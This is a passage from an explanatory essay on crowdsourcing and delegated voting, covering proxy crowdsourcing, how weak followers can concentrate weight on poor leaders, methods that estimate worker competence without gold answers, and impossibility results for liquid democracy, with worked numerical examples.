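| Counting dots | 0–1,000 | 25 | 211 dots | 208 dots | −1.5% |
| Comparing dots | 2 | 25 | 33.6% | 34.2% | +1.9% |

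The error fell on six of the seven tasks, but by a large amount only on flags. The result for heads of countries means little, because twelve workers with equal votes already made only one mistake in every ten surveys. The paper also rounds both figures so coarsely that the true reduction could be anywhere from nothing to almost 20%.

The group may also have swapped the names of the flag and dog datasets in one of its papers. In an early version of their work on proximity weighting, Meir and colleagues used the same two sources and found that the plain vote of ten workers was wrong on 3.3% of the flags and 13.4% of the dogs. Proximity weights cut those errors by 9% and 30%. These figures look much like those in the table with the names swapped, so the largest gain may have been on the dog breeds.

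Meir and colleagues' figures also suggest that an organiser may not need followers at all. With ten complete answer sheets, proximity weighting reduced the error on the Golden Gate photographs by 24%, compared with 13% for proxy crowdsourcing. The two tests used different numbers of workers and questions, so the comparison is rough. Cohensius and colleagues compared proxy crowdsourcing only with equal votes. They don't show that spending a third of the money on followers would beat buying 12 complete sheets and weighting those workers by disparity, which costs nothing extra.

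### Where the gains came from

Proxy crowdsourcing draws on 28 people instead of 12, but sampling the crowd more widely does not by itself reduce error. Cohensius and colleagues tested this by spending the whole budget on workers who each answered only some of the questions, with equal votes. The error was the same as with 12 complete sheets. This makes sense, because each question still gets about 12 answers from randomly chosen workers, and the average number of mistakes doesn't depend on whether the same 12 people answer every question.

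The improvement comes from the weights. In a test on the flags with 10 leaders and 30 followers, the most accurate leader received about twice the weight of the least accurate one. More accurate leaders generally received more weight, with an exception at the bottom of the ranking that the next section discusses. When Cohensius and colleagues gave the same leaders equal votes, the error was substantially higher.

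#### Spread of competence

Cohensius and colleagues simulated several crowds with roughly the same average competence but different spreads. Followers helped only in the crowds where competence varied widely. If all the leaders are about equally good, it hardly matters which one a follower chooses.

The real datasets fit this pattern. The standard deviation of workers' individual error rates was 23 percentage points on the flags, 16 on the Golden Gate photographs, 13 on the dogs and on the heads of countries, and 11 on comparing dots. The method's gains fall in the same order. On the numerical tasks, the method helped more with building heights, where the standard deviation of workers' errors was 58% of the average error, than with counting dots, where it was 27%.

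Even the 11 points for comparing dots overstate the differences in skill between those workers. They amount to a standard deviation of 2.9 wrong answers over 25 pairs, and luck alone would have produced about 2.5 if all 41 workers had been equally competent. The followers therefore had very little difference in skill to detect. Proximity weighting also gained almost nothing on this dataset. On the flags, luck would account for a standard deviation of only about 5 questions out of 126, compared with the observed 30. Those workers fell into two groups, one much more accurate than the other.

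#### Number of options and questions

Extra answer options should help followers, as they help proximity weighting, because two workers who are both wrong are less likely to give the same answer. Cohensius and colleagues therefore expect larger gains on questions with several options, but call their evidence anecdotal. It is thin, since the gain was larger on the Golden Gate photographs, which had two options, than on the dog breeds, which had ten.

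A longer survey should also help. Each follower answers a fixed fraction of the questions, so she shares 25 questions with each leader on the flags but only 4 on the Golden Gate photographs. With only 4 shared questions, many leaders will tie or win her vote by luck. Cohensius and colleagues point out that the longest survey showed the largest gain, but this is a single dataset, and the argument would fail if the flags and dogs have been mislabelled. The seven tasks also differ in options and spread, so comparing them cannot isolate the effect of length. A controlled comparison supports only the effect of spread.

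#### Share of the budget spent on followers

As the organiser moves money from leaders to followers, the error first falls and then rises. The best share for followers ranged from a third to a half, depending on the dataset. It was a third for the flags with a budget of 12 sheets. Above the best share, the method can be less accurate than equal votes without followers.

Cohensius and colleagues explain this by the need for some good leaders to choose from. Followers are no use, however many there are, if none of the leaders deserves their votes. Suppose that one worker in five is strong. Eight randomly chosen leaders include at least one strong worker 83% of the time. If the organiser spends two thirds of the budget on followers, he can afford only four leaders, and the figure falls to 59%.

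### How often a competent follower picks the worse leader

Cohensius and colleagues also prove a bound that partly explains why better leaders get more weight. It applies to one follower choosing between two leaders on yes-or-no questions under the one-coin model. The stronger leader has competence p_h, the weaker leader p_l and the follower p_z, all above 1/2. The follower shares K questions with both leaders.

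Each shared question counts as +1 if the follower agrees only with the weaker leader, −1 if she agrees only with the stronger one, and 0 otherwise. She chooses the weaker leader if the total is positive, chooses the stronger one if it is negative, and splits her vote if it is zero.

When the follower is right, she agrees only with the weaker leader with probability p_l(1 − p_h), and only with the stronger one with probability p_h(1 − p_l). The average score is the difference between the two, p_l − p_h. When she is wrong, she agrees with whichever leader is also wrong, and the average score becomes p_h − p_l. She is right with probability p_z, so the overall average is

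p_z(p_l − p_h) + (1 − p_z)(p_h − p_l) = −(p_h − p_l)(2p_z − 1).

This is negative, so the total favours the stronger leader in the long run. To end at zero or above, the average over the K questions has to exceed its expected value by at least (p_h − p_l)(2p_z − 1). Hoeffding's inequality, a standard result on averages of independent quantities, limits how often this can happen. For scores between −1 and +1, the average exceeds its expected value by t or more with probability at most exp(−Kt²/2). Therefore

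P(follower picks the weaker leader or ties) ≤ exp(−K(p_h − p_l)²(2p_z − 1)²/2).

The bound falls exponentially as the number of shared questions grows, and doubling the gap between the leaders cuts the number of questions needed to a quarter. If the follower is guessing, p_z is 1/2 and the bound is 1, which is uninformative. Guessers are equally likely to favour either leader, so their votes split roughly evenly. The proof does not cover followers who do worse than chance.

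For surveys of realistic length, the bound is very weak. Suppose the follower has a competence of 0.7 and the leaders' competences differ by 0.2. With 25 shared questions, the bound is exp(−0.08), or 0.92. Lowering it to 0.05 would require about 940 shared questions, which means a survey of about 4,700 questions if each follower answers a fifth of them.

The follower actually does much better than that. If the leaders' competences are 0.8 and 0.6, direct calculation gives these results:

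| Shared questions | Picks the stronger leader | Ties | Picks the weaker leader | Stronger leader's average share of the vote |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 48% | 26% | 27% | 60% |
| 25 | 68% | 10% | 22% | 73% |

About 200 shared questions would reduce the chance of a tie or a wrong choice to 5%. Five questions are a poor test of two leaders, but the organiser combines many followers' choices, so he only needs them to choose the better leader somewhat more often than the worse one.

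The weights still depend heavily on the number of shared questions. With 20 such followers and five shared questions each, the two leaders would have average weights of about 13 and 9, a ratio of 1.5 to 1. With 25 shared questions, the ratio would be 2.4 to 1. With very many, all 20 followers would choose the stronger leader and the ratio would be 21 to 1. The ideal log-odds weights for competences of 0.8 and 0.6 have a ratio of 3.4 to 1. A leader's weight therefore depends on how easily followers can tell the leaders apart as well as on how good the leader is.

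The same derivation shows how much extra answer options should help. If a question has c options and all the wrong ones are equally tempting, the factor 2p_z − 1 becomes p_z − (1 − p_z)/(c − 1). For a follower with a competence of 0.7, this rises from 0.4 with two options to 0.6 with four. The number of shared questions needed for the 5% guarantee then falls from about 940 to about 420, which is still more than three times the number in the flag survey.

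The evidence for the improvements that Cohensius and colleagues measured therefore comes from the data. The bound shows which way competent followers lean, but it is too weak to predict a gain on any of the seven tasks. It also doesn't account for the four leaders that the organiser gave up in exchange for the followers.

### When workers choose their own leader or role

In the main tests, a program matched each follower with the nearest leader. In an earlier version of the experiment, Cohensius and colleagues let followers choose from a fixed set of leaders, paid them according to the number of correct answers, and then asked them to explain their choice.

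Some followers replied that they had chosen a leader more or less at random, and one explained, "I was unsure about my choices". The others had looked for a leader whose answers resembled their own. One of them wrote that choosing "someone who guessed like I did would save time" and would probably lead to similar results.

Cohensius and colleagues take this to confirm that followers tend to choose the closest leader. The evidence is slight, because the paper doesn't report how many followers gave each kind of answer or how often they chose the closest leader. Neither quoted follower describes trying to find the most accurate leader, although accuracy determined their pay. Without an answer key, a follower has little to judge the leaders by except her own answers. Comparing answers leads a competent follower towards good leaders, but it doesn't alert a confidently mistaken follower to her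 errors.

Cohensius and colleagues also suggest letting workers choose their role. Everyone would answer a sample of the questions, then either leave and become a follower or finish the survey and become a leader. A bonus would be designed to encourage the stronger workers to stay. In preliminary experiments, for which the paper gives no figures, the self-selected leaders' combined answers were more accurate with followers' weights than without them.

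This suggests that followers can still add something after workers have sorted themselves. The paper doesn't report whether self-selection beats assigning roles at random. Self-selection should raise the leaders' average competence, but it could also make the weights less informative. If mostly strong workers stay as leaders, the leaders will differ less from one another and the followers will be weaker. Reducing the followers' competence from 0.7 to 0.55 multiplies the number of shared questions the bound requires by 16.

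## When weak workers follow the same leader

Followers improve the result only if they tend to pick the better leaders. Cohensius and colleagues prove their bound only for followers who beat chance, but the calculation behind it works for any competence. On each question that a follower shares with two leaders, her agreement favours the better one by an average of

(2p_z − 1)(p_h − p_l),

where p_z is her own competence and p_h and p_l are those of the better and the worse leader. The second factor is always positive. The first is zero if she is guessing and negative if she does worse than chance, so a follower with p_z below 1/2 leans towards the worse leader.

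Suppose she is right 35% of the time and the two leaders are right 80% and 30% of the time. The formula gives −0.3 × 0.5 = −0.15. She agrees with the better leader on 41% of questions and with the worse one on 56%, mostly because she and the worse leader are both wrong. With 25 shared questions, she gives her vote to the worse leader about 80% of the time and to the better one about 14% of the time, and splits it otherwise.

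A follower at 0.35 chooses as consistently as one at 0.65, but in the opposite direction, and the organiser can't tell them apart from their votes.

Extra answer options lower the accuracy below which followers favour the worse leader. If θ is again the probability that two wrong workers give the same answer, this threshold is p_z = θ/(1 + θ). With four options and evenly spread errors, θ is 1/3 and the threshold is 25%. If all wrong workers give the same answer, θ is 1 and the threshold is back at 50%.

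### The weakest leader on the flags

Cohensius and colleagues saw signs of this reversal in their test on flags with 10 leaders and 30 followers. They ranked the leaders by accuracy and averaged each rank's weight over 5,000 random draws. Less accurate leaders mostly received less weight, but the weakest leader received more than some of those ranked above. They say this is common and attribute it to a group of workers who do worse than random clicking and usually give their votes to the weakest leader.

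With four options, a worker who clicks at random gets 75% of the flags wrong on average. The average worker got 38% wrong. If workers were equally accurate within each of the two groups described earlier, the worse group could do worse than random clicking only if it contained less than about 29% of the workers. A larger group would have to do better than random clicking, and its members would favour the weakest leader only if they often made the same mistakes.

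Careless workers could also produce the pattern without being misled. Two people who choose "Africa" for every flag always agree, although each is right only about a quarter of the time. Shah and Zhou, who collected the data, paid a fixed 4 cents for the 126 flags and, under their simplest bonus rule, another 4 cents for each correct answer to eight gold questions. Someone who clicked through without looking could expect 12 cents, while a worker who got all eight right earned 36. Cohensius and colleagues don't report which wrong answers the weak workers gave, so the cause is unclear.

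The harm on the flags was limited, and the weighted answers were still more accurate than an equal vote.

### How much damage ten votes can do

Suppose ten leaders and 30 followers answer two-option questions. Nine of the leaders are right 80% of the time and the tenth only 30%, and the leaders err independently. Ten weak followers back the weakest leader, who therefore has a weight of 11. The other 20 followers spread their votes evenly over the nine good leaders, so each of those has a weight of 1 + 20/9, or about 3.22.

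The total weight is 40, so a wrong answer wins with more than 20. When the weakest leader is wrong, the crowd is wrong too if at least three of the nine good leaders are also wrong, because 11 + 3 × 3.22 = 20.7. This happens on 26% of those questions. If the ten leaders had equal votes, five of the nine good leaders would also have to be wrong for the wrong answer to win, or four for a tie. With ties broken by a coin toss, the crowd would then err on only 5% of those questions.

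| How the votes fall | Error when the weakest leader is wrong | Error on all questions |
|---|---|---|
| Ten leaders have equal votes | 5% | 4% |
| Ten followers back the weakest leader and 20 spread evenly over the rest | 26% | 18% |
| Ten followers back the weakest leader and 20 back one good leader | 20% | 20% |
| The organiser removes the weakest leader and the other nine have equal votes | 2% | 2% |

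In the third row, all 20 competent followers choose the best leader, who then has 21 of the 40 votes and decides every question alone. The votes of the weak followers and the other eight good leaders no longer affect the result. If the best leader is no better than those eight, the crowd errs on 20% of questions. If the best leader is right 90% of the time, the crowd errs on 10%, but an equal vote in the same group would err on only 3%. Competent followers can therefore do almost as much damage as weak ones when they all follow a single good leader. A cap on each leader's weight, which a later section covers, limits the damage in both cases.

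The example assumes that all ten weak followers find the weakest leader. With 25 shared questions, a follower at 0.35 would find that leader only about six times in ten, because one of the nine good leaders will often match her answers by luck. If four of the ten votes went to good leaders instead, the crowd would err on about 9% of the questions that the weakest leader gets wrong. With 100 shared questions, the same follower would find the weakest leader about nine times in ten. A longer survey therefore helps weak followers find bad leaders as well as helping competent followers find good ones.

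### With very many questions, one leader decides everything

By the same reasoning as for disparity, a follower with error rate f and a leader with error rate e disagree on a fraction f + (1 − 2f)e of two-option questions. If f is below 1/2, disagreement rises with e, so the follower disagrees least with the best leader. If f is above 1/2, disagreement falls as e rises, so the follower disagrees least with the worst leader. A follower who guesses at random (f = 1/2) disagrees equally often with every leader, and no other follower disagrees least with a leader in between.

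In *Proxy Voting for Better Outcomes*, Cohensius and colleagues prove that the chance of a follower choosing any leader other than the best or the worst falls exponentially as the number of questions grows. In the limit, these two leaders share all the votes, and whichever has more than half decides every question.

A large crowd with equal votes needs an average competence above 1/2 to be right, but when workers follow leaders, more than half of the followers have to beat chance. Suppose 40% of a large crowd are right 90% of the time and 60% are right 45% of the time. The average competence is 0.63, so an equal-vote majority would almost always be right. But given enough questions, the 60% all back the worst leader, and the crowd is right only 45% of the time.

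A crowd may lose accuracy by delegating, even if the best leader ends up in charge. Cohensius and colleagues consider a population whose error rates are spread evenly between 0 and 0.66. About 24% of these voters err more than half the time and would back the worst leader, but the other 76% outvote them and put the best leader in charge. The best of n randomly chosen leaders has an expected error rate of 0.66/(n + 1). A simple majority vote among the same n leaders errs as often as a majority vote among n voters who each err 33% of the time.

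| Number of leaders | Error if the best leader decides | Error of a plain majority |
|---|---|---|
| 11 | 5.5% | 11.7% |
| 35 | 1.8% | 1.8% |
| 101 | 0.65% | 0.02% |

Handing control to the best leader therefore helps a small group, which can't average out its members' errors, but it makes a large group much less accurate. With 101 leaders, the error becomes about 30 times as large.

Cohensius and colleagues also consider leaders who abstain when their vote can't change the outcome. All leaders except the best one then abstain, but the result stays the same because the followers had already left the others without influence. With equal votes and enough questions, every leader casts the deciding vote on at least one question, so they all vote. If leaders can also pass on the votes they receive, as in liquid democracy, chains of delegation can concentrate weight further.

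### Why weak voters do not always gather

Real votes looked much less extreme when Cohensius and colleagues tested the theory on records of people's preferences. In one dataset, French voters had marked which of the 16 candidates in the 2002 presidential election they approved of. In the others, people had ranked types of sushi or university courses. The researchers turned each ranking into yes-or-no questions about whether a person preferred one option to another, and used 15 of these questions at a time. Preferences have no correct answers, so the researchers treated the whole population's majority view as the truth and counted each disagreement with it as an error.

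Voters who agreed more with the majority view received more weight, and the best of them received considerably more. Weight did not concentrate on the worst voter. Proxies brought the result closer to the majority view in every dataset, except with very small groups in the French election data. Their advantage grew quickly with the number of active voters.

Cohensius and colleagues explain this by the Anna Karenina principle, under which each bad voter departs from the majority on different questions. A supporter of a small left-wing party and a supporter of a small right-wing party may both be far from the majority view, but they are also far from each other. Two voters who each depart from the majority on 40% of questions could do so on entirely separate ones and agree on only 20%. Under the one-coin model they would agree on 52%. These differences can protect a crowd only up to a point,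 because on two-option questions, two voters who each depart from the majority 70% of the time must do so together on at least 40% of questions.

Other features of the test made it unlikely that weak workers would gather behind the same leader. With only 15 or 16 questions, the test was far from the limit of many questions, where every follower finds the best or the worst leader. And because the majority view counted as correct, the average voter was bound to be right at least half the time. When a crowd labels photographs, most of its members can be wrong, so their average accuracy can fall below half.

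The danger is therefore greatest when weak workers make the same mistakes, as recent language models often do. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) reports that when models answered a question incorrectly, they chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. A majority vote of 15 models was right on 84.3% of the questions, and the best single model on 90.5%. At least one model was right on 98.4%. If two wrong models match each other 87% of the time, a follower whose competence is below about 47% leans towards the worse leader, so having several options provides almost no protection on such questions.

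### What agreement alone can reveal

If errors do scatter evenly, the organiser can detect a weak crowd without any verified answers, provided the questions have at least three options. Rozza, Mambelli and colleagues (2026) prove in *A Jury, Not an Electorate* that the organiser can work out every worker's competence from the workers' answers, even if everybody does worse than chance. The proof requires at least three workers who are not purely guessing, and their errors must be independent.

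The proof uses agreement among three workers as well as between pairs. Consider three workers who are each right two thirds of the time on questions with three options, and three others who are always wrong. In either trio, any two workers agree on half of the questions, so pairwise agreement isn't enough to distinguish the trios. But all three workers agree on 30.6% of questions in the first trio and only 25% in the second.

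In general, how often two workers agree depends on the product of their edges over chance, which is positive whether both edges are positive or both are negative. How often three workers agree also depends on the product of all three edges, which is negative if all three are negative. With K options, the three-edge product is multiplied by 1 − 1/(K − 1)². This factor is 3/4 for three options but zero for two, so on a two-option question the third worker adds nothing and the mirror problem remains.

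Once the organiser has estimated a worker's competence p, Rozza and colleagues give each answer a weight of

ln(p(K − 1)/(1 − p)).

This is the log-odds weight from the first section, extended to K options. It is zero for a guesser and negative for a worker whose accuracy is below 1/K. With four options, a worker who is right 10% of the time gets a weight of −1.10, so each of their answers counts against the option they chose. Proxy crowdsourcing has no negative weights, so a leader always gains from the backing of weak followers.

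Rozza and colleagues tested a version of this method on 1,560 questions with nine small language models of up to 3 billion parameters. It used probabilities or repeated samples to measure how strongly each model favoured each option, rather than taking one answer per model. The method was right 76.9% of the time, two percentage points more than the best single model, and did about as well as the same rule with weights learned from correct answers. Using the models' full distributions over the options accounted for 8.4 points of its advantage over a plain majority vote, and the weights accounted for 5.5.

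A plain majority vote was right about 63% of the time in that test, so the crowd did no worse than chance. The guarantee also fails when one wrong answer attracts nearly everyone, because it assumes that every wrong option is equally tempting.

### Checking a few answers to find the reliable minority

An organiser with only a few leaders can test each of them. In the example with ten leaders, suppose each answers 20 gold questions, whose correct answers the organiser already knows, and the organiser drops anyone who gets fewer than ten right. A leader who is right 30% of the time fails this test about 95% of the time, while one who is right 80% of the time almost never does. The test takes 200 answers in total and removes the leader the weak followers would gather behind.

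Testing becomes expensive when the crowd is large, and may be impossible without a ready supply of gold questions. Steinhardt, Valiant and Charikar (2016), in *Avoiding Imposters and Delinquents*, show that an organiser can then rely on a minority of good workers without knowing in advance who they are. Each worker rates a random selection of items, such as essays or translations, and the organiser also rates a few. A fraction α of the workers is reliable. The rest may do anything, including colluding with full knowledge of how the reliable workers behave. The organiser wants to find the best fraction β of the items.

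The reliable workers broadly agree about which items are best, so they form one large camp. If a fraction α of the workers are reliable, there can be at most 1/α separate camps of that size, which means at most three when α is 30%. The organiser has to rate only a few items himself to see which camp's ratings match his own. Without his ratings, he couldn't identify a reliable minority, because a group of dishonest workers could copy its pattern of ratings with the items swapped around and look just as consistent.

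Finding the camps is the hard part because two workers in a large job seldom rate the same items. Steinhardt and colleagues treat the ratings as a table with most of its entries missing. If the reliable workers' rows were complete and free of noise, they would all show the same items as best. The algorithm therefore looks for a completed table that fits the observed ratings and has few distinct patterns among its rows. It then scores each row against the organiser's own ratings and averages the rows that match them best.

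Neither the organiser nor any worker has to do more when the numbers of workers and items grow together. For an average shortfall in quality of at most ε, on a scale from 0 to 1, the required numbers of ratings grow in proportion to these quantities:

- 1/(βα³ε⁴) for each worker
- ln(1/(αβε))/(βε²) for the organiser

The theorem does not specify the constant factors, but even without them the formulas show how quickly the number of ratings required grows. Suppose 40% of the workers are reliable, and the organiser wants the better half of the items and accepts a shortfall of 0.2. The formulas then give about 160 ratings for the organiser and nearly 20,000 for each worker. Halving the share of reliable workers multiplies each worker's load by eight, and halving the permitted shortfall multiplies it by 16.

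Steinhardt and colleagues show that the organiser's share of the work is close to the minimum, but they think the workers' share is probably higher than it needs to be. They hope for a formula that would reduce the 20,000 to about 60. Their result shows that the approach can work in principle, but an organiser can't use it to decide how large a survey to run until someone proves such a formula or tests the method on real workers.

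The scheme assumes that reliable workers err independently. They may be harsher or more lenient than the organiser, as long as they also see a clear difference in quality wherever he does. The scheme makes no assumption about the errors of weak workers. If they all make the same mistakes, they form a separate group, which the organiser can identify using his own ratings.

Meister and Valiant (2017), in *A Data Prism*, ask how small the reliable minority can be on yes-or-no questions. They give an example in which the workers' answers fit only two possibilities, that every correct answer is "true" or that every one is "false". A single verified answer decides between them. More generally, if each worker answers r random questions and reliable workers have an error rate of f, a few verified answers are enough whenever the share of reliable workers exceeds

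1/(2 − 2f)^r.

With ten questions each and no errors, the threshold is one worker in 1,024. With an error rate of 10%, it is one in 357. Below the threshold, the unreliable workers can answer in a way that leaves no information in the data.

The number of verified answers needed depends on how accurate the organiser wants to be, not on how many questions there are. But the number of workers must grow in proportion to the number of questions raised to the power r, where r is the number of questions each worker answers. If there are 100 questions and each worker answers ten, that is about 100 billion billion workers. The result is more useful when each worker answers only two or three questions, but the share of reliable workers must then exceed a quarter (for two questions) or an eighth (for three), even if reliable workers never err.

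An organiser can also use verified answers to remove workers who get them wrong. An earlier analysis of this approach assumed that reliable workers never make mistakes, so they survive every round and eventually form the majority. *Semi-verified PAC Learning from the Crowd* (2021) relaxes this assumption by allowing each round to remove some reliable workers, as long as it removes a larger share of the bad ones.

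### Testing a few workers and inferring the rest

*Deep Bayesian Trust* (Goel and Faltings, 2019) uses gold questions to measure a few workers, then uses those workers to measure others. The first workers each answer some gold questions and some new ones, and the organiser estimates their accuracy from the gold questions. More workers then answer the same new questions, and the organiser estimates their accuracy from how often they agree with the first group. The organiser can then use their answers to test the next group, and so on.

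The general method estimates how likely a worker is to give each answer for each possible true answer. In the one-coin model with two equally common answers, it comes down to one formula. If a worker agrees with a peer on a fraction A of their shared questions and the peer's competence is q, the worker's competence is

p = (A + q − 1)/(2q − 1).

A worker who agrees on 68% of questions with a peer at 0.8 is therefore also at 0.8.

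The formula also works for peers who do worse than chance. The follower in this section's first example was right 35% of the time and agreed with one leader on 56% of questions and with the other on 41%. Proxy crowdsourcing would give her vote to the first. An organiser who knew her competence would estimate the first leader's competence at 0.30 and the second's at 0.80, so her answers would count in favour of the better leader. Weak workers mislead the organiser only when he doesn't know they are weak. Only peers who are guessing are useless, because their agreement with others shows nothing about the others' competence, and the scheme doesn't use their answers to test anyone.

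Goel and Faltings use the estimates to set payments. For two options, a worker earns an amount proportional to her accuracy when the answer is "yes" plus her accuracy when it is "no", minus 1. In the one-coin model this is 2p − 1, or 0.6 for a worker with accuracy 0.8 and zero for a guesser. Her pay doesn't depend on her peer's competence, whereas under Dasgupta and Ghosh's scheme it does. Honest effort pays best whatever the other workers do, as long as the payments are large enough to make the effort worthwhile. It also requires her to be right more than half the time on both kinds of question. If she isn't, she may earn more by changing her answers, but this would make them more accurate.

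The scheme greatly reduces how many gold questions workers have to answer. In a simulation, Goel and Faltings gave 30 gold questions to only five workers, then used peers to evaluate groups of 25, 125 and 625 more. That took 150 gold answers. Giving 30 gold questions to each of the 780 workers would have taken 23,400, and reusing the same questions so often makes them likely to leak. On average, a third of the simulated workers reported honestly and earned positive rewards, a third ignored the questions and earned about zero on average, and a third reported the opposite of what they saw and lost money.

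In a small study on Mechanical Turk, people who worked under the scheme spent longer on difficult yes-or-no questions about language and answered more of them correctly. Goel and Faltings call the study preliminary.

The theory assumes that workers share very many questions with their peers, and short surveys make the estimates imprecise. With 30 gold questions, the standard error for a worker of competence 0.8 is about 0.07. With 30 questions shared with a peer of competence 0.8, it is 0.14, and with a peer of competence 0.6 it is 0.45, which makes the estimate almost useless. These figures also assume that the organiser knows the peer's competence exactly. After the first group he has only an estimate of it, so errors can build up along the chain. He also needs to know how common each answer is, but he can estimate this from the gold questions. If everyone in the early groups guesses, no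 one can test the next group, and he must go back to giving everyone gold questions.

Shared mistakes are a more serious problem, because the formula assumes that a worker and her peer err independently. Two independent workers with accuracy 0.6 agree on 52% of questions. If shared mistakes raise their agreement to 55%, an organiser who knows the first worker's accuracy will estimate the second's at 0.75, and will carry that error over to everyone the second worker helps to test. Because three percentage points are enough to cause this, organisers should not use workers who resemble one another, such as several versions of one language model, to test each other. Steinhardt and colleagues' scheme is safer because only its reliable workers need to err independently, but it requires far more answers from each worker.

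## When voters choose their own delegates

In proxy crowdsourcing, a program passes each follower's vote to the leader whose answers are most similar to the follower's own. In delegated voting, voters choose their own delegates, and they often know more about one another than a program can infer from a few shared answers. For example, a member of a professional body may be unable to answer a technical question but know which colleague to ask.

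Under liquid democracy, each voter either votes or gives her vote to a delegate, who may pass on both votes. *Cycles in Liquid Democracy* (Brill, Colley and colleagues, 2026) calls the resulting sequence of voters a delegation chain. If Ann delegates to Ben, Ben delegates to Carla, and Carla votes, Carla casts three votes.

The delegation graph shows these choices, with an arrow from each voter who delegates to the person she chose. Anyone who delegates has a weight of zero. Any other voter's weight is one for herself plus the number of people whose arrows lead to her, directly or through others. Interaktive Demokratie's *Modeling Liquid Democracy* (2026) lists other features of real systems, including delegation by topic and the right to take a vote back, which models that look only at chains of delegation leave out.

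Kahng, Mackenzie and Procaccia (2021), in *Liquid Democracy*, judge delegation by its gain on a two-option question:

gain = P(crowd is right with delegation) − P(crowd is right when everyone votes directly).

### Following a better voter can still hurt

Kahng and colleagues use a star-shaped network, in which everyone knows the same person, to show how delegation can make a crowd less accurate. Take 100 voters who are each right 60% of the time and one voter at the centre who is right 80% of the time. If all 101 vote, the majority is right about 98% of the time. If the 100 delegate to the centre, she casts every vote and the crowd is right 80% of the time. Delegation lowers the crowd's accuracy by about 18 percentage points, even though every delegated vote went to a more accurate voter.

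Delegation has raised the average competence behind each vote from 0.60 to 0.80, but it has replaced 101 independent judgements with one. As the crowd grows, the gap widens, because a direct vote's chance of being correct approaches 100% by the jury theorem, while the central voter's stays at 80%.

By the log-odds formula, the centre's answer should get about 3.4 times the weight of anyone else's, so the first two delegations would have made the crowd very slightly more accurate. Ten delegations would have lowered accuracy to about 95%, and 50 would have let the centre decide alone. But a voter who is thinking of delegating can't tell whether she would be the second to do so or the fiftieth.

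### Why no local rule is safe

In Kahng and colleagues' model, each voter knows some of the others and may delegate only to those who are more competent than she is by at least a fixed margin. This assumption favours delegation, because it rules out delegating to someone less competent and makes circular delegation impossible.

A delegation rule, or mechanism, gives the probability that a voter delegates to each person she approves. The rule is local if these probabilities depend only on whom she knows and whom she approves. With a margin of 0.15, a voter at 0.6 who knows four people at 0.9, 0.8, 0.7 and 0.5 approves the first two. A local rule might have her pick one of them at random, or delegate only if she knows more people she doesn't approve than people she does. A rule that lets her delegate only to someone who will not delegate in turn isn't local, because she would need to know whether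 her acquaintances will delegate.

Kahng and colleagues ask two things of a rule:

- Do no harm: for any loss ε > 0, however small, there is a crowd size beyond which the gain is at least −ε in every network.
- Positive gain: there is some fixed γ > 0 such that, for every sufficiently large crowd size, the gain is at least γ in at least one network.

Positive gain is easy to achieve. If each voter who is right with probability 0.3 is paired with an acquaintance who is right with probability 0.7, a direct vote is right half the time, because the two groups cancel out. If every weaker voter delegates to her partner, only the stronger voters decide, each independently and with two votes. With 51 pairs, the majority is then right 99.9% of the time.

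Kahng and colleagues prove that no local rule has both properties. Positive gain requires some delegation, so there must be numbers m and k for which a voter who knows m people and approves k of them delegates with a positive probability, ρ. Because the rule is local, every voter with the same m and k delegates with that probability, whatever the rest of the network looks like.

Kahng and colleagues then build a network full of such voters. It has k strong voters, the centres, and a large number of weaker ones, the leaves. Each leaf knows all the centres and m − k other leaves, so she approves exactly k of her m acquaintances. The remaining voters know nobody and always vote directly. Kahng and colleagues choose the number and competence of these direct voters so that the right answer reliably wins a direct vote, but by a margin small enough for the leaves' delegations to wipe out whenever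 the centres are wrong.

For example, suppose that under some rule, each voter with one approved acquaintance delegates with probability 0.1. In a crowd of a million, 100,000 leaves are each right 60% of the time and know one centre, who is right 80% of the time. Everyone else is right 49.1% of the time. A direct vote produces about 501,900 correct votes, give or take 500, so the crowd is almost always right. When 10,000 of the leaves, or 1% of the crowd, delegate, the number of correct votes from everyone except the centre falls to about 495,900. The centre's 10,001 votes now decide the outcome, so the crowd is wrong 20% of the time.

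With k centres, each of competence p_c, the crowd is wrong at least whenever all of them are, which happens with probability

(1 − p_c)^k.

This loss may be small, but it doesn't shrink as the crowd grows, because k depends on the rule, not the size of the crowd. A more cautious rule therefore reduces the loss without removing it. If voters delegate only when they approve at least three people, the whole crowd may still approve the same three. If each of these three centres has a third of the votes and is right 80% of the time, their majority is right 89.6% of the time, while a large enough crowd voting directly is right almost always. Letting voters rank the people they approve doesn't help either, because all the centres in the proof are equally competent.

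Even one delegation can matter if the vote is close enough. In another of Kahng and colleagues' examples, all but two voters are either always right or always wrong, and those who are always right outnumber the others by one. The remaining two voters have competences of 1/3 and 2/3. Under direct voting, the crowd is right if at least one of these two is right, which happens 7/9 of the time. If the weaker delegates to the stronger, the crowd is right only 2/3 of the time.

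The theorem concerns the worst possible network, and Kahng and colleagues leave open how delegation performs on a typical one. It also applies only to rules that voters can follow without coordination. A central organiser can achieve both properties by capping how many votes anyone can receive, as long as nobody is almost always right or almost always wrong. The next section covers caps.

### Three further objections

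*A Contribution to the Critique of Liquid Democracy* (Caragiannis and Micha, 2019) adds three negative results. It finds networks in which natural local rules do much worse than both a direct vote and giving every vote to one person. This can happen in a star if we lower the centre's competence to 0.65 and add a voter who is right 99% of the time but whom nobody knows. If everyone follows the centre, the crowd is right 65% of the time, compared with 98% for a direct vote and 99% for the unknown expert alone.

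They also show that delegating to voters who are less informed than the best available expert can considerably improve a crowd's chance of being right. Suppose ten voters are guessing. Each knows a different acquaintance who is right 70% of the time, and all ten know the same expert, who is right 80% of the time. If all 21 people vote, the crowd is right 85% of the time. If the ten guessers all choose the expert, she has 11 of the 21 votes, so the crowd is right 80% of the time. If each chooses her own acquaintance, the crowd is right 93% of the time.

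Finding the delegations that give a crowd its best chance of being right is computationally hard in general, so even an organiser who knows everyone's competence may be unable to find them for a large network. If the organiser can set voters' weights freely, calculating the best ones takes only one logarithm per voter. Liquid democracy restricts the possible weights, because votes can move only between people who know each other and no vote can be split.

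Caragiannis and Micha also dispute the assumption that voters delegate to people who are more competent. A voter who is right 10% of the time is in effect 90% sure of the wrong answer, so someone who is usually right looks badly misinformed to her. They therefore assume that voters who are right more than half the time delegate to better voters, and that those who are right less than half the time delegate to worse ones. As the previous section showed, followers who choose a leader by comparing answers behave the same way.

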